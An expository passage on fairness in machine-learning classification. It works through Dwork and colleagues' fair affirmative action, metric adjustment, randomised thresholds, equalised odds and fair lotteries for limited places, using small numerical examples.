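Dwork and colleagues therefore keep parity and relax the Lipschitz condition between members of S and members of T. Preferential treatment means treating the groups differently, so some relaxation is unavoidable. They add that distances between the groups may be less reliable than distances within them. Their method, which they call *fair affirmative action*, has three steps:

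1. Give each member of S a set of stand-ins from T, each with a probability. Taken together, the stand-ins must cover T evenly, up to a permitted gap ε. The stand-in probabilities of two members of S may differ by no more than the distance between those two people. Among all the ways of doing this, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins.
2. Run the Fairness LP on T alone.
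3. Give each member of S the average of their stand-ins' odds.

For the eight applicants, the cheapest way to move S onto T would pair each member of S with the T applicant who scored 0.25 higher. But this assigns different stand-ins with certainty to people who are only 0.25 apart, so it fails the condition within S for the same reason that a cut-off does. The stand-ins have to be random. The best permitted map raises the average distance from 0.25 to 0.276. The table shows each S applicant's probabilities in 24ths:

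| S applicant's score | T's 0.25 | T's 0.5 | T's 0.75 | T's 1 | Resulting chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.635 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.760 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.885 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.969 |

Every row adds up to 24, so each S applicant has a full set of probabilities. Every column also adds up to 24, so the stand-ins cover T evenly. Neighbouring rows differ by exactly 0.25 in total variation, the most the condition allows.

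The best rule for T alone gives its members acceptance chances of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. The S applicant with score 0 then gets a chance of (14 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.75 + 1.5 + 1.5)/24, or about 0.635, and the other S applicants' chances are calculated in the same way. Both groups have an expected acceptance rate of 81.25%, and the vendor expects about 2.29 mistakes.

Imposing parity leaves the acceptance chances of T's members unchanged, which is possible because the vendor has no fixed number of places to fill. In S, the three weaker applicants gain, and the one with score 0 gains most, rising from 0.25 to 0.635. The strongest member of S falls from 1 to 0.969, because one eighth of their stand-in probability falls on a T applicant who might be rejected.

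### What the method keeps and what it gives up

Parity holds because the stand-ins cover T evenly, so the average chance over S equals the average chance over T. If the permitted gap is ε, the two averages can differ by up to ε. The Lipschitz condition holds within T because the LP enforces it there. It holds within S because step 1 applies it to the stand-in probabilities, and converting stand-ins into chances is post-processing.

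Once parity is imposed, applicants with the same score can have different chances if they belong to different groups. At a score of 0.5, the chance is 0.885 in S and 0.75 in T. At a score of 0.25, it is 0.760 in S and 0.5 in T. The parity guarantee limits only the difference between the groups' averages, so *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* is wrong to describe it as a limit on how the same individual's odds change with group membership.

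Dwork and colleagues bound how much the odds of a member x of S and a member y of T can differ beyond d(x, y). Each stand-in z for x is in T, so the odds of z and y differ by at most d(z, y), which by the triangle inequality is at most d(x, y) + d(x, z). Averaging over the stand-ins shows that x's and y's odds differ by at most d(x, y) plus x's average distance from the stand-ins. The average excess over all members of S is therefore at most the average distance in step 1, even with the worst y for every x.

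For the eight applicants this bound is 0.276, but the actual average excess is about 0.08, and only four of the sixteen cross-group pairs violate the condition. In the two-cluster population the average excess is much larger, at 0.8, which is as large as the bound allows. To cover T evenly, eight ninths of the stand-in probability of each lower-cluster member of S must fall in the upper cluster. These members of S therefore have an 89% chance of seeing the better advertisement, while a member of T with an equivalent record never sees it. When the groups are far apart, the guarantee permits very unequal treatment of people whom the metric regards as identical.

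Dwork and colleagues reject the simpler option of keeping parity and the limits within each group but dropping the limits between groups, because it brings back the self-fulfilling prophecy. A hostile vendor could leave the members of T, ordered from weakest to strongest, with chances of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, and give the members of S, in the same order, chances of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Both groups would have a rate of 81.25%, and neighbours' chances within each group would differ by no more than 0.25, but the vendor would be favouring the weakest members of S. Under fair affirmative action, the vendor cannot do this without also favouring the weakest members of T, because strong members of S have mostly strong stand-ins in T.

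### What reweighting the loss changes

As described so far, the vendor's preferences about members of S play no part, since the LP runs on T with T's losses. Dwork and colleagues' full version replaces the loss for each member y of T and outcome a with

L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σ μ_x(y) · L(x, a), summed over all x in S,

where μ_x(y) is the probability that y stands in for x. Each member of T now carries the losses of the S applicants they represent. The T applicant with 0.25, for example, stands in mostly for the two S applicants whom the vendor wants to reject.

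For the eight applicants, the reweighted loss only breaks a tie. On T alone, acceptance chances of 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.75 expected mistakes, the same as 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. But the higher chances would carry over to S and raise its acceptance rate to 93.75%. The vendor would then expect 2.54 mistakes overall instead of 2.29, so minimising the reweighted loss gives the lower chances.

The data owner may still prefer to omit the reweighting. Dwork and colleagues mention a vendor that asks to omit it because it has done no market research on S. They also mention a hypothetical legal rule, based on past discrimination, that denies the vendor a say in how S is treated.

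### Adjusting the metric instead

Another approach keeps the Fairness LP but changes the distances. Dwork and colleagues connect it with one justification for affirmative action, the argument that the metric misses potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On this view, one of the strongest members of S resembles one of the strongest members of T, even if their scores differ. The task is then to find the metric closest to the original that makes the earthmover distance between the groups small. Dwork and colleagues suggest changing the distances between the groups rather than within them, and leave open how to measure closeness to the original metric.

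For the eight applicants, adding 0.25 to the score of everyone in S is enough to produce parity. Every distance between a member of S and a member of T changes by 0.25, and distances within the groups stay the same. The two groups now have identical scores, so the earthmover distance is 0 and every fair classifier produces parity. The vendor can reduce its expected mistakes to two, judged by its original wishes. One way is to keep T's odds as they were and give the members of S the same four odds, from weakest to strongest.

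| Rule | Acceptance rate in S | Acceptance rate in T | Expected mistakes | Chances at score 0.5 (S, T) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz condition for everyone, no parity | 62.5% | 81.25% | 1.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Lipschitz condition and parity for everyone | 75% | 75% | 2.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Fair affirmative action | 81.25% | 81.25% | 2.29 | 0.885, 0.75 |
| Adjusted metric | 81.25% | 81.25% | 2 | 1, 0.75 |

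The vendor loses less under the adjusted metric than under fair affirmative action because the adjusted metric constrains people's chances of acceptance, whereas fair affirmative action constrains their stand-ins. The constraints on stand-ins forced fair affirmative action to blend the stand-ins of S applicants even where their chances of acceptance did not require it. However, the adjusted metric produces a larger difference between the two applicants who scored 0.5.

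Both approaches require knowing who belongs to S, and both treat people differently because of it. A US lender that used either for race would run into the same rule as one that built race into its metric from the start. Dwork and colleagues left the technical problem of overlapping protected groups for later work. A member of two such groups would need odds that satisfy both sets of requirements.

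### Later methods that trade the two aims off

In 2013, Richard Zemel, Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues replaced the stand-ins with a small set of learned *prototypes*. *Approaches to Fair Classification* (Pitassi and Zemel, 2019) summarises the method. It uses each person's features to calculate their probability of being assigned to each prototype, and each prototype has its own probability of a yes. Training minimises a weighted sum of the prediction error and the differences between the groups' shares of each prototype. If the shares are equal, a vendor that sees only the prototype cannot break parity. But the method does not enforce a Lipschitz condition, and Zemel and his colleagues measured the consistency of predictions between similar people only after training.

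Later versions described by Pitassi and Zemel replace the prototypes with richer representations and train a second model to predict each person's group from them. The first model learns representations that make this prediction fail. This protects against a malicious vendor only to the extent that the vendor can't predict group membership better than the second model.

Parity can also be imposed partially. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) uses a parameter to set how far each group's scores move towards a common distribution, and considers individual fairness only within groups. Xu and Strohmer illustrate a similar procedure with predicted college grades. They average the predictions for the man and the woman at the same percentile of their respective groups, then move each prediction part of the way towards that average.

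Suppose each of the eight applicants starts with a chance equal to their score, so that T's average chance is 25 percentage points higher than S's. Averaging the chances of applicants with the same rank in their groups gives both groups chances of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The S applicant with a score of 0.5 now has a chance of 0.625, while the T applicant with the same score has 0.375. Moving only halfway to these values leaves a gap of 12.5 points between the groups and gives these two applicants chances of 0.5625 and 0.4375. Any movement towards these values breaks the Lipschitz condition, because it gives two applicants with the same score different chances.

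Xu and Strohmer interpret this as a conflict between two ideas of similarity. The procedure treats people alike if they hold the same position in their own group, while individual fairness compares their positions in the whole population. They also show that adding random noise to the adjusted scores does not repair the violation. The two applicants' average scores still differ if the noise has mean zero, and their score distributions still differ if the noise has the same distribution for both.

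Parity is easier to reconcile with a looser similarity rule, which requires only that people closer than ε get results within δ of each other. This allows some unequal treatment even at distance 0. Xu and Strohmer prove that full parity satisfies the looser rule if δ exceeds ε by at least twice the largest change to anyone's score. The largest change among the eight applicants is 0.125, so a margin of 0.25 is enough. With a margin of 0.125, the guarantee covers moving only halfway to parity.

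Most current methods use penalties. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review sixteen works that address both kinds of fairness, nine of which intervene during training. The typical objective is a weighted sum of the prediction error, a penalty for unfairness between groups and a penalty for unfairness between individuals. The designer chooses the weights, and the reviewers find little guidance on how to do so.

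Putting a weight on the gap between the groups' rates can also give an all-or-nothing result. Suppose the vendor keeps the Lipschitz condition for all eight applicants and tolerates some gap. Each percentage point of gap reduces expected mistakes by 0.04, from 2.5 at parity to 1.75 at a gap of 18.75 points. The best rule therefore keeps the whole gap if the penalty per point is below 0.04 mistakes, and removes all of it if the penalty is above 0.04. No weight singles out a gap in between, but a penalty on the square of the gap can, and so can a cap. With a cap of 10 points, the vendor expects 2.1 mistakes.

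Zuo and Khalili use such a cap. They draw a random threshold from a separate distribution for each group, and choose the distributions with a linear program. One of their tests uses 5,000 simulated loan applicants, drawn from the credit-score distributions of Black and non-Hispanic white Americans. In the table, F1 measures accuracy and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The ratio is the largest difference in treatment per unit of distance between any two people.

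| Rule | F1 | Largest ratio | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed threshold | 0.986 | 4.4 | 35.5 points |
| Random threshold | 0.986 | 1.0 | 35.6 points |
| Fixed threshold for each group, with a parity limit | 0.857 | 21.6 | 11.5 points |
| Random threshold for each group, cap of 10 points | 0.818 | 1.0 | 11.4 points |
| Random threshold for each group, cap of 4 points | 0.756 | 1.0 | 5.0 points |

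Without a parity limit, randomising the threshold improved individual fairness without reducing accuracy, but it did not narrow the gap between groups. With a limit, randomising gave an F1 about 0.04 lower than fixed thresholds did at nearly the same gap, and halving the gap lowered F1 by a further 0.06. On a second dataset, of law students, F1 rose slightly as the limit tightened, from 0.554 to 0.575. This can happen because the linear program minimises the error rate, not F1.

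Zuo and Khalili conclude that they improved both kinds of fairness. However, their distance between two people includes race, coded as 0 or 1. A Black and a white applicant with the same credit score are therefore at distance 1, which allows their chances to differ by any amount. The ratio of 1.0 is a constraint only within each group. Like fair affirmative action, their method gives up the guarantee that similar people from different groups are treated similarly, but it sets no bound on how differently they may be treated.

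The distance between the groups matters in practice as well as in theory. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* reports an experiment by Zhou, who edited the census records in the Adult dataset to bring the groups closer to parity. The further apart the groups' features were to begin with, the more individual fairness fell. It was also more likely to fall when the groups differed in their averages than in their spread.

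The evidence is narrow, however. Of the sixteen works that Benítez-Peña and colleagues review, nine test on the Adult dataset and only nine have public code. Only one systematically studies the trade-offs among fairness, accuracy and computation. A 2025 method for predicting online students' results needs so much computation that its designers warn it may be impractical on a small budget.

### Does the conflict lie in the measures?

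Binns argues that individual and group fairness can each express either of two views about why groups differ, so they do not express opposing principles. If the differences come from people's own choices, a regulator can use the scores as they are to measure similarity, or use *equal calibration*, a group measure that requires predictions to be equally reliable in both groups but allows unequal rates of positive decisions. If the differences come from unjust social structures, the regulator can require statistical parity or adjust the similarity metric. In Binns's example, a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by 100 points on average. It then treats an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to one from the other group with 1600.

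Combining unadjusted scores with statistical parity creates the conflict, because the two belong to different views. Many technical papers build in this combination. Benítez-Peña and colleagues, for example, define similarity by people's non-sensitive features, which rules out the SAT adjustment.

The example of the eight applicants supports Binns at both extremes. If the scores are right and reflect choices, the vendor uses the original distances, expects 1.75 mistakes and has no reason to close the gap of 18.75 points. If every score in S is 0.25 too low, the corrected groups are identical and parity follows from the Lipschitz condition. The vendor should then change its preferred decisions and accept three applicants from each group. With acceptance chances of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1 in both groups, it expects only 1.5 mistakes. The T applicant who scored 0.5 has no complaint against the S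 applicant with the same score, because that applicant's real score is 0.75.

Exact parity again conflicts with the Lipschitz condition when only part of the difference between the groups is unjust. If the scores understate S by 0.125, for example, half of the original difference is genuine. The corrected earthmover distance is 0.125, so a fair classifier may still produce a gap of up to 12.5 points. Parity fits only the view that the whole difference is unjust. Binns calls this view and its opposite ends of a spectrum and defends parity as sometimes the simplest workable assumption, which is a weaker claim than saying it is correct.

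A uniform correction also helps members of S who faced no disadvantage. A metric that accounts for individual circumstances can do better. Binns suggests giving an exam score more weight if the candidate took the exam in a second language, which requires no assumption about the candidate's group.

Imposing parity also causes losses that no choice of metric removes. Binns points out that unjust conditions can lower people's actual chances of success as well as their scores, for example if a college treats some students badly. The scores may then accurately predict unjust outcomes. If the regulator adjusts the metric anyway because it considers the difference unfair, the vendor's expected mistakes rise from 1.75 to 2. These mistakes cause real losses, such as unpaid loans, and someone has to decide whether the vendor, its other customers or the public should bear them.

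Xu and Strohmer's impossibility result does not contradict Binns, because it takes the measure of similarity as fixed.

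## Do group-parity rules need chance of their own?

Dwork and colleagues needed randomisation because the Lipschitz condition forbids treating similar people very differently. A rule that only has to equalise acceptance rates across groups has no such restriction, but it can still need randomisation. A group may consist of a few large sets of people with identical records, and a deterministic rule has to accept or reject everyone in a set, so it may be unable to equalise the rates exactly.

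### An example with three lumps

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give a small example. Half the population belongs to group A and half to group D. Everyone has one of two records, x1 or x2, and some people are qualified. The table shows the share of the whole population with each combination of group, record and qualification.

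| Record | A, qualified | A, not qualified | D, qualified | D, not qualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

All members of A have record x1, so a deterministic rule accepts all of A or none of it. D splits evenly between x1 and x2, so the rule can accept none, half or all of D. The two groups' acceptance rates match only if the rule accepts everybody or rejects everybody. Half of the population is qualified, so either choice is wrong for half of the people.

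Agarwal and Deshpande's randomised rule accepts the members of D with x1, rejects those with x2 and tosses a coin for each member of A. Both groups then have an expected acceptance rate of 50%. On average, the coin tosses misclassify half of A, which is a quarter of the population. The rule also wrongly accepts the unqualified members of D with x1, who are an eighth of the population, so its total error is 3/8. Without parity, the best rule would accept everyone with x1 and have an error of 1/4. Parity therefore raises the lowest possible error from 1/4 to 3/8 if the rule can use chance, and to 1/2 if it can't.

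But a person with record x1 has a 50% chance of acceptance in A and is certain to be accepted in D. If the metric compares only records, two people with x1, one from each group, are at distance 0, so the rule violates the Lipschitz condition. It also gives people with x1 better odds in D, where only half of them are qualified, than in A, where three quarters are.

Chance would not help a rule that ignores group membership. If such a rule accepts x1 with probability p and x2 with probability q, A's acceptance rate is p and D's is (p + q)/2. These are equal only if p = q, which makes the error 1/2 again. In this example, chance helps only if the rule treats people with the same record differently because of their group.

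### The best share to accept

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that, for any population, the most accurate rule with parity accepts the same share r of each group, starting with the members most likely to be qualified. If the share runs out partway through a lump, the rule chooses at random within that lump, so at most one lump per group is decided by chance. The proof shows that any other rule with the same share accepts some people while rejecting others in their group who are more likely to be qualified, and that swapping them lowers the expected error.

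Finding r takes little computation. Raising the share slightly admits a few more people from each group. If their average probability of being qualified is s, each of them adds on average 1 − s wrong acceptances and removes s wrong rejections, a net change of 1 − 2s. The expected error therefore falls while s is above ½ and rises once s is below it. The value of s stays constant until a lump in either group runs out, and then it drops. Plotted against r, the error is a chain of straight segments that bends upwards at every join, so it is lowest at a join, at r = 0 or at r = 1. Two groups with ten lumps each have at most 20 shares to check.

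In the example, s is 5/8 (the average of 3/4 and 1/2) until the share reaches 50%. It then drops to 3/8 because D's remaining members are all unqualified, so 50% is the best share. D's first lump ends there, so only A needed the coin. With any two groups, the best share can always lie at the end of a lump in one of them, so only the other group can need a draw.

For the eight applicants, parity alone doesn't require randomisation, because S and T have four members each. The vendor can accept the top two from each group and make one mistake. If the T applicant who scored 0.25 withdraws, however, a deterministic rule can satisfy parity only by accepting everyone or no one, because the groups now have four and three members. The better option is to accept all seven, which makes two mistakes. A randomised rule can accept the top half of each group by taking the top two in S, the top scorer in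 T and, on a coin toss, T's middle applicant. It makes 1.5 mistakes on average. Parity holds only before the toss, since T's actual acceptance rate will be either one third or two thirds.

Agarwal and Deshpande apply the same idea to data that a regulator alters before anyone builds a classifier from it. In their example, a data owner could attach the label "upper" to D's members with x1 and to a random half of A, and "lower" to everyone else. Each label then covers half of each group, so every rule that uses only the labels satisfies parity. The vendor's best rule accepts everyone labelled "upper" and has the same error as before, 3/8. They prove that such a representation can always match the accuracy of the best rule with parity. But a hostile vendor could still satisfy parity while accepting only those labelled "lower".

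### When fixed cut-offs are enough

If the probabilities of being qualified are spread smoothly within each group, with no lumps of people who share the same probability, any selection rate can be reached with some cut-off, so one fixed cut-off per group can achieve exact parity. Real scores usually have lumps, but they are often small. If no lump holds more than 2% of its group, the vendor can choose any cut-off for one group and find a cut-off for the other that brings the two selection rates within one percentage point of each other. Chance therefore matters most for coarse data, such as a yes/no prediction or a five-point rating, and for anyone who insists on exact equality.

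Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, dropped the smoothness assumption for a problem without groups. They consider every performance measure for which correcting a mistake never lowers the score. For any such measure and any randomised classifier, a cut-off rule that draws at random only among people exactly at the cut-off does at least as well. In their smallest example, the classifier cannot tell people apart, though only some are qualified, and the measure multiplies the share of people it rightly accepts by the share it rightly rejects. Accepting everybody and rejecting everybody both score 0, and a fair coin toss for each person scores highest. Randomising in this way never improves plain accuracy, because the accuracy of a mixture of two fixed decisions is an average of their accuracies, so the better of the two does at least as well.

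### Equal error rates

Parity does not depend on whether applicants are qualified. If 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay a loan, a lender who lent to exactly those people would violate parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed *equalised odds* instead. Under this rule, the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay (the *true positive rate*) must be the same in every group, and so must the share among those who would default (the *false positive rate*). A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates.

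Their method is easiest to follow on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each cut-off puts a group at one point, and lowering the cut-off traces a curve from the bottom left corner, where the lender accepts nobody, to the top right corner, where it accepts everybody. The better the score predicts repayment in a group, the closer the group's curve comes to the top left. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point. Fixed cut-offs can achieve this only where the curves meet, which may be only at the corners where the lender accepts nobody or everybody.

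In a constructed example, the score predicts repayment better in T than in S:

| Group and cut-off | False positive rate | True positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 20% | 60% |
| T, strict | 10% | 50% |
| T, middle | 20% | 80% |
| T, loose | 50% | 90% |

If the lender chooses randomly between two cut-offs, the group's expected rates lie on the straight line between the two points. Suppose it applies T's strict cut-off with probability ¾ and its loose one with probability ¼. T's false positive rate is then ¾ × 10% + ¼ × 50% = 20%, and its true positive rate is ¾ × 50% + ¼ × 90% = 60%, the same as in S. T applicants above the strict cut-off always get a loan, those below the loose one never do, and those in between have a 25% chance.

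Mixing cut-offs in this way can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal. The two groups share the region below both curves, so the best common point lies on whichever curve is lower there. The lender must treat every group as if its score were as uninformative as that of the group it predicts worst. Here, chance makes the lender worse at judging T. At the same false positive rate, the middle cut-off would have accepted 80% of the T applicants who would repay, while the mixture accepts 60%, and nobody in S gains a loan from the change. Hardt and colleagues defend the loss as an incentive, because the lender can recover its profit by collecting data that predict repayment better in S.

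Equal opportunity requires only that both groups be at the same height on the graph, so with continuous curves one fixed cut-off per group is enough. Equalised odds also needs no chance if the two curves coincide, even when the same point corresponds to different scores in each group. For example, if group T's scores were all ten points too high, two cut-offs ten points apart would give equal error rates. If the curves don't coincide, smooth scores are not enough, so equalised odds is more demanding than parity in this respect.

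*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) proves this more generally. A deterministic classifier satisfies equalised odds only if the records it accepts cover exactly the same share of each group's qualified people, and likewise for the unqualified. A rule designed for accuracy would rarely meet both conditions. Randomisation can turn an informative yes/no prediction into a decision rule that satisfies equalised odds and is still informative. The prediction divides each group into two parts, and each part gets its own probability of acceptance. With two groups, finding these four probabilities is a linear program.

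Hardt and colleagues measured the cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed that a lender profits from lending to people with more than an 82% chance of avoiding default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Uses chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% | no |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | no |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% | yes |
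| Statistical parity | 69.8% | no |

The only rule that needed a random draw cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. Mixing cut-offs has nevertheless become a standard tool. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses it to equalise error rates across groups, then changes the stakes of the decision so that positive predictions are equally reliable too.

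Chance cannot usefully reconcile equalised odds with statistical parity when groups repay at different rates. If a share b of a group would repay, the group's acceptance rate is b times the true positive rate plus (1 − b) times the false positive rate. When b differs between groups but the true and false positive rates do not, the acceptance rates match only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The rule must then accept people who would default as often as people who would repay. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example with mortgage applicants, in which a third of one group and a tenth of the other repay on time. The rule that meets both standards accepts 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who don't, as a lottery would.

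### More than two outcomes

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of outcomes without assuming smooth scores. The best classifier starts with the probability that each outcome is correct for a person, then adjusts those probabilities according to how likely the person is to belong to each group. It picks the outcome with the highest adjusted score, so it needs chance only to settle ties.

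Zhang and colleagues smooth the classifier to make it easier to compute, giving each outcome a chance proportional to e^(score/τ). The smaller τ is, the less chance is involved. If two outcomes have adjusted scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the first has a 73% chance when τ is 0.1 and a 99.995% chance when τ is 0.01. Smoothing lowers accuracy by at most τ times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, or about 1.4 percentage points for four outcomes and a τ of 0.01. Errors in estimating the scores have a larger effect as τ shrinks, so τ can't be arbitrarily small. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a τ so small that they describe the randomised classifier as "already nearly deterministic".

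Ties are not always rare, though. In the example with two lending groups, T's target lies below its curve. A rule that follows adjusted scores acts as a fixed cut-off within T, so it stays on the curve and misses the target unless "yes" and "no" tie for every T applicant. Zhang and colleagues' methods do not use a person's group at the time of the decision, which should make ties across a whole group less common.

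A nearly deterministic classifier also doesn't help with individual fairness. If τ is 0.01 and an outcome's score rises from 0.02 below the only other outcome's score to 0.02 above it, the chance of that outcome rises from 12% to 88%.

### People who adjust to the rule

All of these rules treat people's records as given. When people can change their records, a fixed threshold creates jumps in acceptance and effort, which Zuo and Khalili remove by drawing the threshold at random. They assume that a single score ranks everyone by their probability of being qualified, and that the effort needed to raise it depends only on the size of the increase. In their model, people know the threshold before they decide whether to make the effort, and the effort does not make them better qualified.

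The guarantee comes from capping the probability that the draw puts on each unit of the score. With a cap of 0.1, the draw must spread over at least ten units, and the chances of two people one unit apart differ by at most ten percentage points. With the quadratic costs used in the tests, limiting differences in effort to the same degree requires half the cap, so the draw must spread twice as widely.

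To find the most accurate way to draw a threshold at random, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of thresholds into bins, 200 for credit scores and 80 for law students, and use a linear program to choose the probability of each bin. Without a parity requirement, the program gives the bins with the lowest error rates as much probability as the cap allows. Parity is also a linear condition, but requiring it exactly can leave the program with no solution, so they allow a gap.

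On credit scores, a cap of 0.1 lowered F1 only from 0.986 to 0.975. But people in that test gain from effort only if they are within 0.1 of the threshold, on a scale more than ten units long, so few of them can have responded to it at all. The test on law students, which predicts who will pass the bar exam, lets people raise their grade score by up to a whole unit:

| Rule for law students | F1 | Largest ratio of treatment to distance | Gap between groups |
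| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed threshold | 0.680 | 3.16 | 44.3 points |
| Random threshold, cap of 1 | 0.587 | 0.56 | 47.6 points |
| Random threshold, cap of 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.18 | 35.0 points |
| Fixed threshold for each group, with a parity limit | 0.642 | 12.15 | 4.7 points |
| Random threshold for each group, cap of 1, parity limit of 4 points | 0.575 | 0.69 | 2.6 points |

Randomising reduced accuracy much more here than it did with credit scores. Once the threshold was random, adding the parity rule lowered F1 by only another 0.012 and removed almost all of the gap.

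The draw has a different effect if people know only their odds when they decide how much effort to make. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider scores from 1 to 100, where everyone with 50 or more is qualified and each extra point takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. A fixed cut-off at 52 sorts people perfectly, because those with 50 and 51 find it worth moving up and those with 49 do not. With one person at each score, the two who move up make a total effort worth one acceptance, although both were already qualified.

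A lottery can make that effort pointless. Suppose the chance of acceptance is one third at 49 and two thirds at 50, and acceptance is certain from 51 up. Each extra point then adds at most a third to a person's chance, which doesn't outweigh the effort of gaining that point, so nobody tries to raise their score. The expected number of mistakes is two thirds. This is the Lipschitz condition again, with the effort of getting from one score to another as the distance.

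Braverman and Garg also prove that such a lottery is unstable. Once people have chosen not to raise their scores, the decision-maker can see who is qualified and would do better to drop the lottery and accept everyone who scored 50 or more. People who expect this have a reason to raise their scores. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the scores themselves noisier, because an institution can more easily commit to not receiving information than to ignoring it.

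## How should the draw be made when places are limited or decisions repeat?

The Lipschitz condition limits how far two people's chances may differ, but it doesn't determine how their outcomes should be drawn together. Different ways of drawing can leave each person's chances unchanged and still produce very different combined results.

### One set of odds, many draws

Suppose the vendor has four places for the eight applicants, and each applicant's chance of getting one equals their score. The chances add up to four, so if the vendor tosses a separate weighted coin for each applicant, it accepts four people on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. It accepts exactly four only 35% of the time, and the number can be anything from one to seven.

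*Systematic sampling* always fills exactly four places. The vendor lays the chances end to end along a line, so that a chance of 0.25 takes up a stretch of length 0.25 and the whole line has length 4. It draws one random number between 0 and 1, marks that point on the line, and then makes another mark at every whole step after it. Anyone whose stretch contains a mark gets a place. If the random number is 0.6, the marks fall at 0.6, 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6:

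| Applicant | Chance | Stretch of the line | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S, score 0 | 0 | none | |
| S, score 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | |
| S, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.6 |
| S, score 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.5 | |
| T, score 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 1.75 | 1.6 |
| T, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 to 2.25 | |
| T, score 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 to 3 | 2.6 |
| T, score 1 | 1 | 3 to 4 | 3.6 |

The probability that a mark falls in a stretch equals the stretch's length, so everyone has the right odds. No stretch is longer than 1, so nobody can get two places.

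However, only four sets of winners are possible with the applicants in this order. The S applicants with 0.25 and 0.5 can never both get a place, because their stretches are side by side and total less than 1 in length. Shuffling the list before the draw allows more combinations without changing anyone's odds. But a fixed order can be useful. The stretches for S add up to 1.5, so S gets one or two places in every draw, whereas separate coin tosses could give it none or three.

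*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2020) uses a different procedure, which takes applicants two at a time. If two applicants have chances of 0.25 and 0.5, one takes the combined 0.75 and the other drops to 0. The applicant who started with 0.5 gets the 0.75 two times out of three, so neither person's overall chance changes. If two chances add up to more than 1, one applicant gets a place and the other keeps the amount above 1. Every exchange settles the outcome for at least one person, and the procedure ends with exactly the right number of places filled.

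### Fitting the odds to the places

Scores rarely happen to add up to the number of places. The *Clipped Linear Lottery* adjusts them. It multiplies every score by the same slope, adds the same amount to every result, and then replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The amount added is whatever makes the chances add up to the number of places. With a slope of 1, the eight applicants get these chances:

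| Score | Applicants | Two places | Four places | Six places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Adding places to a lottery should never lower anyone's chance of selection. This seems like a minimal requirement, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that some lotteries now in use can violate it.

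Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, among all rules that respect the Lipschitz condition and fill the places, this one selects the highest total score on average. Compared with this rule, any rule with a higher total must give one applicant a lower chance and another, with a better score, a higher chance. The first applicant's chance must have been above 0 and the second's below 1, so neither was cut off at those limits. The gap between their chances therefore already equalled the difference between their scores, and the change would widen it beyond what the condition allows.

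With two places, the applicants chosen by lottery have a total score of 1.575 on average. Taking the two best applicants would give 1.75, and equal odds for everybody would give 1.

The result depends on using the scores to measure distance. Bairaktari and colleagues assume that the scores come from a classifier that is already fair under some metric they cannot see. The only way to be sure of respecting that metric is then to keep the gap between any two people's chances of selection no larger than the gap between their scores. If the hidden metric allows larger gaps, the lottery makes people's chances more equal than they need to be.

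If the vendor isn't sure that the scores measure what it wants, Bairaktari and colleagues suggest protecting the applicant whose chance falls furthest as a proportion of their score. When there are too few places, this means scaling all the scores down by the same factor instead of subtracting the same amount from each. With two places, each applicant's chance would be half their score, so the applicants with 0.25 would have a chance of 0.125 and the strongest applicant would fall from 1 to 0.5.

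Both versions assume that the vendor has seen everybody before it decides. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that immediate decisions cannot be fair if the vendor doesn't know how many people will apply and doesn't control the order. Suppose there is one place to fill and one applicant has come. The vendor must accept them with certainty, because otherwise the place could go unfilled if nobody else came. If an identical applicant then arrives, their chance is 0. This is a problem in hiring, where people with friends at a company often hear about a job first.

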